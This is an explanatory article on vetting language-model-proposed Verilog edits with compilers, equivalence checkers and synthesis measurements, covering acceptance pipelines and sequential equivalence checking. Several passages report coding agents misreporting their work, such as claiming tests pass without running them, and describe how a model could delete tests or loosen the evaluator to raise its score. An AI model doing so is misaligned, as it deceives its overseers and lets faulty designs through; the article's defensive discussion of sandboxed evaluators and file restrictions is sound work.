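# Using equivalence checking and synthesis tools to decide which AI-proposed code edits to keep

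## Hardware code, synthesis and what a hallucinated change is

Engineers describe digital circuits in a hardware description language, commonly Verilog, and software turns the description into logic gates. Early versions of this code often work but waste area or power, so engineers have long rewritten it to do the same job with less. Since about 2024, researchers have used large language models for some of this rewriting. Some of the resulting edits produce real savings, but others break the circuit or come with claimed savings that measurements don't confirm. Several recent systems therefore use the model only to propose changes, and decide which to keep using the verification and measurement tools that chip designers already have.

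### From code to logic gates

A digital circuit stores data in registers, each of which holds a few bits. The combinational logic between registers is made of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. It computes new values from the bits it receives and stores nothing itself. On each tick of a clock signal, every register takes in the value at its input and holds it until the next tick. Between ticks, the new values pass through the combinational logic to the inputs of the next registers.

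Register-transfer level (RTL) code describes a circuit as registers and the logic that updates them on each clock tick. It can mislead readers because it looks like ordinary programming. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a review of 102 papers, points out that hardware runs in parallel while software runs in sequence, and that hardware signals must meet strict deadlines. The review places RTL near the start of the design process, after the architectural specification. Functional verification follows, then synthesis, then the placing and wiring of components, physical checks and preparation for the factory. An inefficiency in the RTL can persist through all of these later stages.

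Functional verification mostly means simulation. A program imitates the circuit tick by tick while a testbench, a separate piece of code, feeds in values and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Simulation covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

A synthesis tool translates the RTL into Boolean logic, simplifies it, and picks cells from a library of ready-made logic gates and one-bit registers with known size, speed and power consumption. The result is a netlist, a list of cells and the connections between them. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis* defines synthesis as an automatic conversion into a functionally equivalent circuit at a lower level. The tool may therefore rearrange the logic as long as the behaviour stays the same.

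Tools estimate power, performance and area (PPA) from the netlist. Area is the easiest to estimate because the tool only has to add up the areas of the cells.

A circuit's performance depends on whether signals arrive on time. A value must travel from one register through the logic to the next register before the next clock tick, and the time left over is called the slack. A synthesis report in teaching material from the University of Southampton lists a clock period of 6.00 and a longest path of 5.96, which leaves a slack of 0.04. If the path had taken 6.10, the slack would have been −0.10 and the circuit would have been too slow for its clock. Designers usually quote the worst negative slack (WNS), which is the single worst value, and the total negative slack (TNS), which is the sum of all the negative slacks.

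Power is harder to determine because it depends on the workload, which is the input activity the circuit is handling. Cells leak a little current all the time, but much of the power is used when signals switch between 0 and 1. *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (Chang, Kim and Shin, 2026) studies switching off the clock to registers that have nothing new to store. It estimates that one small processor core, excluding its memory, uses 26 microwatts when idle, 99 under typical use and 192 at peak. A claim such as "this edit saves 10% of power" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the workload.

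### Same behaviour, different circuit

The following example condenses a pair of designs from *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The input `sel` is a four-bit number, so it runs from 0 to 15, and `dout` is a seven-bit register.

```verilog
// Version A: calculate the value
always @(posedge clk)
  dout <= 10 + sel*3;

// Version B: look the value up
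always @(posedge clk)
  case (sel)
    4'd0:    dout <= 7'd10;
    4'd1:    dout <= 7'd13;
    // ... one line for each value from 2 to 13
    4'd14:   dout <= 7'd52;
    default: dout <= 7'd55;
  endcase
```

The phrase `always @(posedge clk)` means "on each rising edge of the clock", and the arrow `<=` puts a value into a register. Version A multiplies and adds. Version B holds the sixteen possible answers in a table, with the last line catching the one remaining case, `sel` = 15, for which 10 + 15 × 3 is indeed 55. No sequence of inputs can tell the two apart. After synthesis with the same commercial tool they nevertheless differ:

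| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 38 | 31 |
| Area (µm²) | 56.39 | 49.74 |
| Power (mW) | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| WNS (ns) | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| TNS (ns) | −0.38 | −0.24 |

Version B is about 12% smaller, draws less power, and misses its very tight clock deadline by less. The synthesis tool is free to rearrange the logic, but its search starts from the structure in the code and follows heuristics, so the starting version can affect whether it finds the better circuit. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that equivalent descriptions give the tool different opportunities for optimization.

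The gains extend to real-world designs. In *Dr. RTL*, by Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a language-model system rewrote 20 of them. Compared with the results of a leading commercial synthesis tool, the rewrites improved WNS by 21% and TNS by 17% on average, with 6% less area. According to *ARES*, by Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues (2026), much RTL code ships correct but unoptimized, whether an engineer drafted it in a hurry or a language model generated it.

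### What the agent does

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools and returns the results to it as text. Cuyckens and colleagues describe RTL optimization as a loop in which the agent takes a working but unoptimized design, edits it, synthesizes it, reads the resulting PPA figures and tries again. The agents that Chang and colleagues built can open and change Verilog files and look up how often a particular register switches under the chosen workload. When an agent submits its final code, the surrounding pipeline keeps the edit only if tools find it equivalent to the original and measure an improvement.

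The agent thus produces an edit and usually describes it in a comment, summary or closing message. It may claim, for example, that the multiplier is gone, the behaviour is unchanged and power should fall, but nothing guarantees that the description matches the edit.

### Hallucinated changes

A hallucinated change is a proposed edit that does not do what the model's output states or implies it does. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) reserves "hallucination" for code that conflicts with external facts, such as a call to a library function that does not exist, and excludes plain syntax errors. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in. They call an off-by-one bound in a sorting routine an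 error because the debugger could repair it this way, and an import of a package that nobody ever published a hallucination because it could not. The distinction is useful for studying models but matters much less to someone deciding whether to keep an edit, because both kinds of fault can do the same damage to a circuit. That person needs to know which check will expose the fault, and on that basis hallucinated changes fall into three kinds.

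**The edit refers to something that does not exist, or does not compile.** The new code might instantiate a module that is nowhere in the project, or use syntax that Verilog lacks. Compilation or synthesis then stops with an error message, usually quickly, so this is the easiest kind to catch. It is also common in software. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 openly available models programming requests, most of them impossible to satisfy, and judged 47% of the resulting hallucinations to be code that parses but installs, imports or calls something nonexistent. We can't infer much from that figure about how often models make this mistake in ordinary Verilog, where the request normally has an answer. In Verilog, however, a misspelled signal name in a submodule's connections creates a new one-bit wire with that name by default, often with no more than a warning. The code then compiles, and the fault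 shows up only as changed behaviour.

**The edit alters behaviour that it should preserve.** Suppose the model writes version B above but ends it with `default: dout <= 7'd52`. The code compiles, synthesizes and gives the right answer for fifteen of the sixteen inputs, so a testbench that tries `sel` only from 0 to 14 reports no failure. An equivalence checker, which compares two designs mathematically over all inputs, returns a counterexample with `sel` at 15, where the original stores 55 and the edit stores 52.

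Lu and colleagues found many such edits when they tested models on 36 designs. DeepSeek V3 always wrote valid syntax, but only 69.4% of its rewrites kept the original function, so roughly three in ten would have compiled and behaved differently. DeepSeek R1 had both the highest share of rewrites with better PPA than the starting code (41.7%) and the lowest share that were functionally correct (61.1%). These models are old now, and current ones probably do better. In 40 failed cases that had passed the syntax check, Lu and colleagues saw wrong Boolean conditions in comparators, registers shared between two uses so that one read stale data, and extra pipeline stages that delayed the output. The delay matters because a circuit that reads the output on a fixed clock cycle will get the wrong value if the correct one arrives a cycle late.

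**The model makes a false statement about the edit's effect.** The code itself may be harmless, but the model says the edit saves power when it does not, or that the tests pass when it never ran them. Synthesizing both versions under the same settings and comparing the reports can expose a false claim about PPA. If the claim concerns power, the comparison also needs a power analysis on a stated workload. Rerunning the tests or checking the log of commands the agent ran can expose a false claim about tests.

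How often this happens depends heavily on what counts. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real software projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used a small trial to look for more blatant lapses, such as claiming that tests pass without having run any. Google's Gemini CLI agent committed one of these lapses in five of eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations never did. Outright invention seems to be rarer, but *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build other agents, describes completion reports in which agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

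More often, the model overstates a real result. Yang, He and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge, and 69.3% overstated success, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The faulty lookup table could easily lead to the same mistake. If the testbench stops at 14, an agent could correctly report that all tests pass and then wrongly claim that behaviour is unchanged.

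### Correct edits without a gain

An edit can also be correct and achieve nothing. Lu and colleagues take an example from an earlier benchmark in which the original code adds zero to a sum, multiplies the same sum by one, and adds the two results. The rewrite doubles the sum. The synthesis tool already removes the redundant operations from the original, so the two versions have identical cell counts, area, power and slack, even though a human reader would call the rewrite an improvement. A model that presents the rewrite as a tidier equivalent is right, but if it claims that the rewrite saves area, the rewrite is a hallucinated change.

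An edit that looks like an improvement in the code can even make the circuit worse. In *SymRTLO*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 model to merge redundant states in a state machine, a circuit that steps through a fixed set of situations, and gave it a detailed procedure. The model cut eleven states to ten, but area rose from 833 to 993 square micrometres and power from 2.25 to 2.28 milliwatts, while the delay stayed the same. Following the procedure exactly gave four states and less than half the original area.

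A high rejection rate is poor evidence of hallucination, because unsuccessful attempts are a normal part of the work. Cuyckens and colleagues note that even a productive run rejects most of its candidates. They count "failed" attempts, where the edit does not compile, synthesize or verify, separately from "stalled" ones, where the edit is valid but brings no improvement.

None of these checks uses the model's explanation as evidence. A compiler, an equivalence checker and a set of measurements would give the same results for an edit whether its explanation was honest, dishonest or missing. This makes them attractive for deciding which edits to keep, but the designer must then trust the tools, the settings someone chose for them and the original design that serves as the standard.

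## How a pipeline lets the model propose and the tools decide

A language model writes the edits, and an ordinary program, often called the controller, decides which ones to keep. The controller runs compilers, equivalence checkers and measurement tools on each edit and applies a fixed rule to the results. It keeps one version of the design as the current best and replaces it only when a new version passes every check and has better measurements.

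### The acceptance rule

In outline the rule looks like this:

```
best = original
repeat until the budget runs out:
    edit = the model's proposal, starting from best
    if edit touches files it may not change:                  reject
    if edit does not compile, or fails the tests:             reject
    if the checker cannot prove edit equivalent to original:  reject
    measure edit with synthesis and power analysis
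    if edit breaks an area or timing limit:                   reject
    if edit is not strictly better than best:                 reject
    best = edit
return best
```

When an edit fails a check, the controller discards it, restores the best version so far and sends the model the reason, which may be an error message, a counterexample or a synthesis report. The original code is the first best version, so if no edit passes, the run returns the original unchanged.

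The clock-gating pipeline of Chang and colleagues follows this outline closely. A sequential equivalence checker compares each submission with the original RTL. The edited design must then use less power than the last accepted version under the chosen workload, exceed the original's area by no more than 10%, and meet timing at the target clock. An agent gets ten submissions, after which the pipeline discards its changes. Four agents work in turn, each starting from the last accepted version with instructions for one power-saving technique.

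Across five designs and three workloads, this flow cut power by 23.6% on average, and every final design was equivalent to its original. A single agent without the instructions cut power by only 8.6%, though its edits went through the same checks. The difference must come from the proposed edits, since the checks can only accept or reject them.

An edit has to pass every check, so the order of the checks affects how long the process takes but not which edits get through. Runs in the clock-gating study took up to 84 minutes, most of it spent on equivalence checking and synthesis, so rejecting broken edits before they reach those tools saves time. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to programs for graphics processors. Its controller checks for syntax errors and a missing entry point before it lets a candidate occupy a processor. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen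 and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Belgian research centre imec that runs a style check and simulation first, then synthesis and a timing estimate, then a formal check. Placing and wiring the components takes longest, and the system does it only for designs that the gate has already accepted.

### An example run

In this example, the goal is to reduce the area of the circuit from the previous section that stores 10 + 3 × `sel`. The original, version A, calculates the value and occupies 56.39 µm². The testbench tests `sel` from 0 to 14. The sequence below is hypothetical, but the areas of version A and the correct lookup table are measured.

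| Edit | Tests | Equivalent to version A? | Area (µm²) | Decision | Current best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup table, last line stores 52 | pass | no, differs at `sel` = 15 | not measured | reject | version A |
| 2. Lookup table, last line stores 55 | pass | yes | 49.74 | accept | edit 2 |
| 3. Edit 2 with its lines in another order | pass | yes | 49.74 | reject | edit 2 |
| 4. `10 + sel + (sel << 1)` | pass | yes | 54.10 | reject | edit 2 |

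Edit 1 changes the behaviour, and the counterexample shows exactly where, so the model can fix the error in edit 2. Edit 3 is correct but brings no improvement. Edit 4 is also correct and would have beaten version A, but it now has to beat edit 2. If the budget had run out after edit 1, the pipeline would have returned version A.

### Why the original stays the reference

The example compares every edit with version A, even after the gate has accepted edit 2. If the checker never erred, comparing later edits with edit 2 instead would give the same results, because two designs equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. The choice of reference matters once the gate has accepted a wrong edit.

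Suppose a wrong setting made the checker ignore `sel` = 15, the gate accepted edit 1, and someone then corrected the setting. If each accepted edit became the new reference, the checker would compare edit 2 with the faulty table and reject it for storing 55. With version A as a fixed reference, edit 2 passes the equivalence check.

A fixed reference prevents a false acceptance from becoming the standard for later edits, but it does not remove the faulty version. Edit 2 still has to be smaller than edit 1, and a fault sometimes saves area, so the gate may reject a correct edit 2 and keep the faulty edit 1. To remove the faulty version, someone has to check the current best again. A fixed reference also does not help if the checker misses the same fault every time. After many accepted edits, the current design may look very different from the original, which can make equivalence harder to prove.

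The same reasoning applies to limits on area. Chang and colleagues allow area to grow by up to 10% over the original. If each of their four agents could instead add 10% to the previous agent's result, the area could grow by 46% without any single step breaking the limit. Power is different because each accepted version is meant to use less than the one before.

### Keeping the model out of the decision

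In both KernelArc and ChipArc, the model proposes code but has no part in judging whether it is an improvement, so a false claim about savings cannot get an edit accepted.

The model's explanations can still help the search. ChipArc requires its repair agent to give a diagnosis, a planned change and a predicted effect with each edit. The controller records these separately from the measured outcome. An accepted edit does not count as proof that the explanation was right, since the edit may work for a different reason.

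Restricting which files the model may edit prevents another way of bypassing the tools. A model with write access to the whole project could delete a failing test, relax the clock deadline or change the reference, either to cheat or just to clear an error message. ChipArc therefore gives each task a list of files the model may edit, and the controller rejects changes to any others before any tool runs. On tasks where the model replaces a stretch of text in a file, the controller also rejects the edit as ambiguous if that text occurs more than once. The model has no access to hidden reference designs or private tests.

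Requiring *strict* improvement prevents the pipeline from endlessly swapping one design for another of equal quality. Each such swap would risk a false acceptance for no gain. KernelArc goes further and requires a candidate to win by a preset margin, which is sensible for running times because they vary slightly between measurements.

HORIZON, an NVIDIA system described in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), is built around the version-control system git, which it uses to keep accepted edits apart from rejected ones. A passing edit becomes a commit, a permanent checkpoint with the tool results attached, while a failing edit is only recorded in a log. The experiments covered writing, repairing and testing RTL, and judged each candidate solely by whether it passed the benchmark's own checks. After the first round, 47.8% of the tasks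 had a passing solution. By the end all of them did except one, whose failure the researchers attributed to a defect in the benchmark. The slowest group needed 82 rounds.

### Ranking partial progress and auditing the decisions

A yes-or-no rule gives the controller no way to choose between two failing candidates. ChipArc ranks them instead. If `best` is the current version, `edit` the proposal and `r` the rank that the controller computes from the tool results, the rule is

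```
new best = edit    if r(edit) > r(best)
           best    otherwise
```

The rank is a list of measurements, which the controller compares from left to right, moving to the next one only to break a tie. On CVDP, a benchmark of Verilog design problems, the first measurement is how far a candidate gets. One that does not compile ranks below one that compiles but fails a test, and one that passes every test ranks highest. The next measurement is the share of tests passed, followed by finer details such as the number of mismatches. The rank does not depend on the length of the code or the model's own assessment of it.

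The same rule works for optimization when the rank uses different measurements. Wang and colleagues tried this on a small encryption accelerator. Each candidate had to pass every check, including a bounded formal one, and then improve a rank based on area and estimated running time. After 1,492 evaluations and $55 in model fees, area had fallen by 68% and energy per operation by 83%. The starting design was a naive one written by a language model, so an expert's design would have left much less room for improvement.

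The rule guarantees what Wang and colleagues call "rank monotonicity", which means that within one repair attempt, the current best design never gets worse as measured by the configured tools. The guarantee covers only what those tools measure, so a design with a fault that the tests miss can still become the current best. Wang and colleagues found at least 31 wrong designs among 448 that had passed the official tests.

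It is less clear whether always returning to the best version helps a system find good designs. ChipArc, which does this, solved an average of 88.7 of 92 CVDP tasks over three runs. ACE-RTL, an earlier system, solved 83.3 when Wang and colleagues reran a modified version with the same model. It always continues from its latest candidate, so a bad edit becomes the basis for the next one. But ChipArc also starts fresh when an attempt fails and shares repair notes between tasks. Without the fresh starts, it averaged 85.0, and its lead over ACE-RTL was about as large as the variation between runs. The stronger reason for restoring the best version is that it keeps a bad last edit out of the result.

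ChipArc also keeps records that let others check whether the controller followed its rule. For every candidate, it stores the tool results, the rank and the decision, and labels the files with digests, short codes calculated from their contents. If anyone alters a file later, its digest no longer matches. A separate audit program uses these records to check that each accepted candidate outranked the current best, that no exploratory branch overwrote the current best, and that the final design is the one recorded in the log.

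Wang and colleagues ran the audit over their main experiments, and it reproduced all 866 acceptance decisions and 345 final states without finding a violation. The audit ran neither the language model nor the verification tools, so it takes little compute and does not depend on a model that might give different output the second time or that its provider might have withdrawn. For the same reason, it cannot detect errors in the tool results. If a simulator wrongly reported a pass, the audit would find that the controller had responded correctly to the wrong report. Anyone who doubts the tool results would have to run the tools again on the stored designs.

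### Letting a model rewrite the search

The simplest form of the rule is greedy, which is a weakness because some good designs are several edits away and the first edit makes the circuit worse. A controller that always restores the single best version will keep undoing that first edit before later ones can improve the circuit.

ChipArc sometimes lets the model continue from a rejected candidate in a temporary branch, for at most three steps and six repair rounds. KernelArc lets the agent keep working from a correct candidate that came close to the record, without changing the record. In both systems, the model can explore from an inferior version, but a version must outscore the current best to replace it as the pipeline's result.

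A pipeline can also optimize how much freedom, and what kind, it gives the model. In *Meta-RTL*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to do this. They call the program that runs the search a harness. It writes the prompts, passes tool results to the model, decides which candidates to keep working on and allocates the budget. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, edits the RTL under the current harness, while a second, stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the logs and rewrites the harness.

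Neither model can change the evaluator, which fixes the synthesis settings, the sequential equivalence check, the score and the budgets. The harness runs in a sandbox, where it can request an evaluation but cannot change how evaluation works. Without this separation, the easiest way for the second model to raise the score might be to loosen the equivalence check. Even with it, a long search for higher scores may find any blind spot the evaluator has.

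The search began with a minimal harness that edited the RTL and read the standard tool reports. In each of eight rounds, the second model submitted up to two new harnesses and could first try each one on up to five designs. The evaluator then ran each harness on 20 development designs, allowing 50 tool evaluations and about $6 in model fees per design. Every run started from the original design, which scored zero and served as the fallback.

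In one revision, the second model found from the logs that many edits failed before reaching synthesis and that the search often stopped early. It predicted that the first model would do better if it wrote small programs to transform the RTL and if the harness let the search run longer. On four trial designs, the average score (a weighted sum of the relative gains in WNS, TNS and area) rose from 0.08 to 0.23. A later harness scored lower than its predecessor, but the second model built on it and produced the best harness, so the outer search also benefited from not being greedy.

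Xiong and colleagues compared that harness with Dr. RTL, a system that Fang and colleagues designed by hand. Dr. RTL draws on a library of 47 rewriting strategies learned from earlier runs. Both systems used the same model, tools and budgets.

| | 20 development designs | 10 unseen designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, Meta-RTL | 0.263 | 0.266 |
| Average score, Dr. RTL | 0.187 | 0.139 |
| WNS violations, Meta-RTL relative to Dr. RTL | −7.8% | −20.5% |
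| TNS violations, Meta-RTL relative to Dr. RTL | −11.0% | −14.0% |
| Designs on which Meta-RTL had the smaller area | 14 | 7 |

The unseen designs are a better test than the development designs. Xiong and colleagues picked the winning harness out of 16 by its score on the development designs, so some of its lead there could be luck. On the unseen designs, it scored higher than Dr. RTL in eight of ten cases. One large design accounts for much of the improvement in timing, but the average score is still 79% higher without it. The main reservation is that Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, and language models' results can vary a lot between runs.

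The winning harness keeps several verified versions at once, each with a different balance of timing and area. On one small control circuit, it kept a version that shortened the slowest path from eight levels of logic to five but took up 14.2% more area. It later simplified that version's output logic, which made the circuit 8.2% smaller than the original and also faster. Dr. RTL, which promotes a single candidate at a time, tried 50 edits on the same circuit and ended with the original. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the memory of alternative versions, the average score on the unseen designs fell from 0.266 to 0.189.

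Developing the harness cost an estimated $510. It is cheaper to run than Dr. RTL, and based on Xiong and colleagues' figures, the savings would cover the development cost after about 200 designs.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea of checking each output instead of trusting its producer dates from the 1990s, when the untrusted producers were compilers and strangers on a network. A compiler translates a program into another language, usually one closer to the machine, and a bug in the compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation after the compiler runs, instead of proving the compiler itself correct. They argued that such a proof is extremely hard and has to be redone whenever the compiler changes, which discourages anyone from improving the compiler.

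Pnueli and colleagues' method takes a source program and the compiler's output and looks for a proof that the output correctly implements the source. If the attempt fails, it produces a counterexample. The method does not depend on how the compiler produced its output. They developed it for a compiler that translates SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to inputs, into C. One step in SIGNAL becomes a series of steps in C, so the method compares the two programs only at a chosen point in the C program's main loop, where their variables should agree.

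The argument applies even more strongly to language models, because nobody knows how to prove that one will always rewrite Verilog correctly, and a new model replaces the old one every few months. A gate that checks only the edit can stay the same when the model changes. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran ChipArc with two different models. Pnueli and colleagues treated a counterexample as evidence of a compiler fault that somebody needed to fix, but in an RTL pipeline counterexamples are routine, and the controller rejects the edit and continues.

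A year before translation validation, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) addressed the related problem of how to run a program from an untrusted source at full speed without endangering the rest of the system. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read, and the sender must supply a proof that the program obeys it. Finding the proof may be difficult, but the receiver can check it quickly with a short, simple program. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program still obeys the policy.

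*Proof-Carrying Code* guarantees that a program obeys a safety policy, which is much weaker than showing that two programs do the same thing. RTL pipelines are closer to translation validation, because they check equivalence and because the model supplies an edit without a proof, leaving the checker to find one. Recent work has revived both approaches. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) uses language models and the proof checker Lean for translation validation in LLVM, a widely used compiler system. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a language model proposes actions, and a small program allows or blocks each one using rules that Lean has checked.

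Both older methods were designed so that users have to trust very little. Necula's receiver relies on the safety policy and a short proof checker. Pnueli and colleagues split their tool into a complicated part that searches for the proof and writes it down, and a part that checks the proof and is simple enough to verify almost by reading it. The RTL pipelines of Chang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues instead act on the verdict of large commercial equivalence checkers, with no second program to check the proof behind that verdict.

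## How sequential equivalence checking proves two designs behave alike

The acceptance rule depends on the verdict of an equivalence checker. The lookup table is an easy case because the value entering `dout` depends only on `sel`, which has sixteen possible values. In most circuits, though, registers feed back into the logic that updates them, so an output can depend on every input since reset. Sequential equivalence checking (SEC) proves that two such circuits, run from their starting states, give the same outputs for every input sequence of any length.

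### A controller and two edits

The controller below waits for a `start` signal, reports that it is busy for two cycles, and then goes back to waiting.

```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) {s2, s1, s0} <= 3'b001;
  else begin
    s0 <= s2 | (s0 & ~start);
    s1 <= s0 & start;
    s2 <= s1;
  end

assign busy = s1 | s2;     // original
// Edit A:  assign busy = ~s0;
// Edit B:  assign busy = s1;
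```

The controller resets to state 001, with the bits written in the order s2, s1, s0, and stays there while `start` is 0. When `start` is 1, it moves to 010, then to 100, and then back to 001. No input sequence leads to any of the other five bit patterns.

Edit A replaces the OR gate with an inverter, which is correct because the controller is busy exactly when it is not waiting. Edit B needs no logic gate for the output, but it drops the second busy cycle. Choosing between the edits by area alone would favor edit B.

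| State | Next state (`start` = 0 / 1) | Reachable? | `busy`, original | `busy`, edit A | `busy`, edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 / 000 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 001 / 010 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 100 / 100 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 101 / 110 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 001 / 001 | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 001 / 011 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 101 / 101 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 / 111 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

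### The combined machine

To compare two designs, a checker first joins them into one. It places them side by side, feeds both the same inputs, and adds a flag that is 1 whenever any pair of corresponding outputs differs. Engineers call the result a miter or product machine. If `s` is the state of the original, `t` the state of the edit and `x` the shared input, the combined machine is:

```
starts at:   (s_init, t_init)
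each cycle:  s becomes next1(s, x),  t becomes next2(t, x)
flag:        1 if out1(s, x) differs from out2(t, x), otherwise 0
```

*Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) defines two circuits as equivalent if this flag stays at 0 under all possible input sequences. Checking equivalence therefore means checking whether the combined machine can reach a state in which some input raises the flag. Because the definition refers only to outputs, the two designs may have different numbers of registers and use them for different things.

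For a tiny design, a program can check whether two copies behave alike by listing the states they can reach together. It begins with the starting state, repeatedly adds every state reachable in one more clock tick, and stops when nothing new appears. The controller joined to edit A has six register bits and therefore 64 combined states, but the list ends after three because the two copies always move together. Listing states quickly becomes impractical as designs grow. A machine with 100 register bits has about 10^30 states, and even the compressed representations that tools used in the 1990s did not work for many larger circuits. The methods below avoid listing states.

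### Why a combinational check can give the wrong answer

Much of the industry relies on a simpler method, combinational equivalence checking. The checker pairs each register in one design with a register in the other and treats the register values as free inputs, as if any combination could occur. It then proves that paired registers always receive the same next value and that the outputs agree, so it doesn't have to reason about sequences of clock cycles. Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues (2006) describe practice at IBM in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* and report that this was by far the most widely used kind of formal verification. Engineers usually use it to confirm that synthesis has not changed a design's behavior, and it scales to whole chips.

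The combinational check finds that the registers match in edit A, since the edit didn't change their update logic. But the outputs differ on four of the eight bit patterns, so the check rejects a correct edit. Its counterexample might be the state 000, which the controller never enters. Drechsler, Günther and Stubert explain in *Efficient (Non-)Reachability Analysis of Counterexamples* that this kind of counterexample gives values for inputs and registers without showing whether the circuit can ever hold them. A counterexample from SEC is a sequence of inputs starting from reset, which an engineer can replay in a simulator.

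The number of differing patterns doesn't help tell good edits from bad ones. Edit B differs from the original on only two patterns, fewer than edit A, but the controller enters one of them, 100, every time it runs.

Engineers can fix a failing combinational check by writing down the facts it lacks, such as that two registers always hold opposite values, but they must then prove each fact. *Seqver* (Kaiss, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2006), which describes Intel's sequential checker, reports that one block had needed hundreds of these facts, but that 50 were enough after engineers rewrote the block in a more abstract form and used the sequential checker.

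A combinational check can also wrongly report that two designs are equivalent if it ignores starting values. Kaiss and colleagues give the example of two registers whose clocks never tick, so each keeps the value it had at power-on. A check that assumes the registers start equal will find that they stay equal, whatever logic feeds them, even though their power-on values may differ.

A system can use both kinds of check. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) used language models to turn pieces of a netlist back into readable RTL. Their system normally checks each piece combinationally, which keeps the proof small, but switches to a sequential check when a rewrite is correct only in the states the circuit can reach, as edit A is.

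### SAT solving and bounded search

Modern checkers turn questions about circuits into Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The solver gives one variable a value, works out which other values must follow, and backs up when it meets a contradiction. It also records the choices that caused the contradiction so that it never tries that combination again. This can still take exponential time, but solvers often settle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. To check a circuit, the tool writes a formula that is true when the two outputs differ. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that there are none, the outputs always match. For edit A, the formula "(s1 OR s2) differs from (NOT s0)" has the solution 000. If the tool adds the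 condition that exactly one state bit is 1, no solution remains.

A formula of this kind describes a single moment. To cover several cycles, the checker makes one copy of the combined machine's logic per cycle and connects each copy's next state to the following copy's current state. For the first three moments after reset, where `m0`, `m1` and `m2` are successive states of the combined machine, the formula is:

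```
m0 is the starting state
AND m1 follows from m0 under input x0
AND m2 follows from m1 under input x1
AND the flag is 1 in m0, m1 or m2
```

This is a bounded check. With edit B, the solver finds a solution in which `start` is 1 in the first cycle. Both designs report busy one cycle after reset, in state 010. Two cycles after reset, in state 100, the original still reports busy and the edit does not. A check that stopped one cycle after reset would have found no difference, even though it would have covered every possible input up to that point.

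Bounded checks are good at finding faults, and a longer check covers more cycles but needs a larger formula. However, a clean result at any depth does not by itself rule out faults in later cycles. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, show when it is safe to stop. If every path of a certain length from the starting state visits some state twice, longer paths cannot reach any new states. The controller has only three reachable states, so a clean check up to two cycles after reset, together with a proof that every three-step path repeats a state, establishes that edit A is correct. In a large design, the longest path without a repeated state may be too long to check, so checkers need another way to cover all cycles.

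### Induction

Induction can prove that two designs' outputs agree over infinitely many cycles using two finite checks. The base case is that the outputs agree in the starting state. The inductive step is that whenever the outputs agree in one cycle, they also agree in the next, for every input.

The step covers every state in which the outputs agree, including states the machine can never reach. This keeps the formula small, since it spans only one clock tick, but it can make the proof fail for a correct edit. Suppose the checker has already established that the registers in the controller and in edit A always hold the same values. The outputs then agree in 001, 010, 100 and 110. The reachable states 001, 010 and 100 lead only to one another, but 110 leads to 101, where the original reports busy and edit A does not. The step therefore fails, even though the real circuit never reaches 110.

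A stronger version, *k*-induction, assumes that the outputs have agreed for *k* cycles in a row and proves that they agree in the next one. With *k* = 2, a counterexample would have to be a state in which the outputs agree, followed by 110 and then 101. In the table, only 011 leads to 110, and the outputs already differ in 011, so two-step induction succeeds. The base case has to cover the first two cycles, which is an ordinary bounded check.

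Raising *k* does not always help. Suppose the checker had not matched the two designs' registers and had to consider states where their values differ. The original could then be in 000 and edit A in 001, with `start` held at 0. Neither design changes state or reports busy, so the outputs agree for any number of cycles. Then `start` becomes 1, and only edit A reports busy. For every *k*, such a run satisfies the assumption and violates the conclusion.

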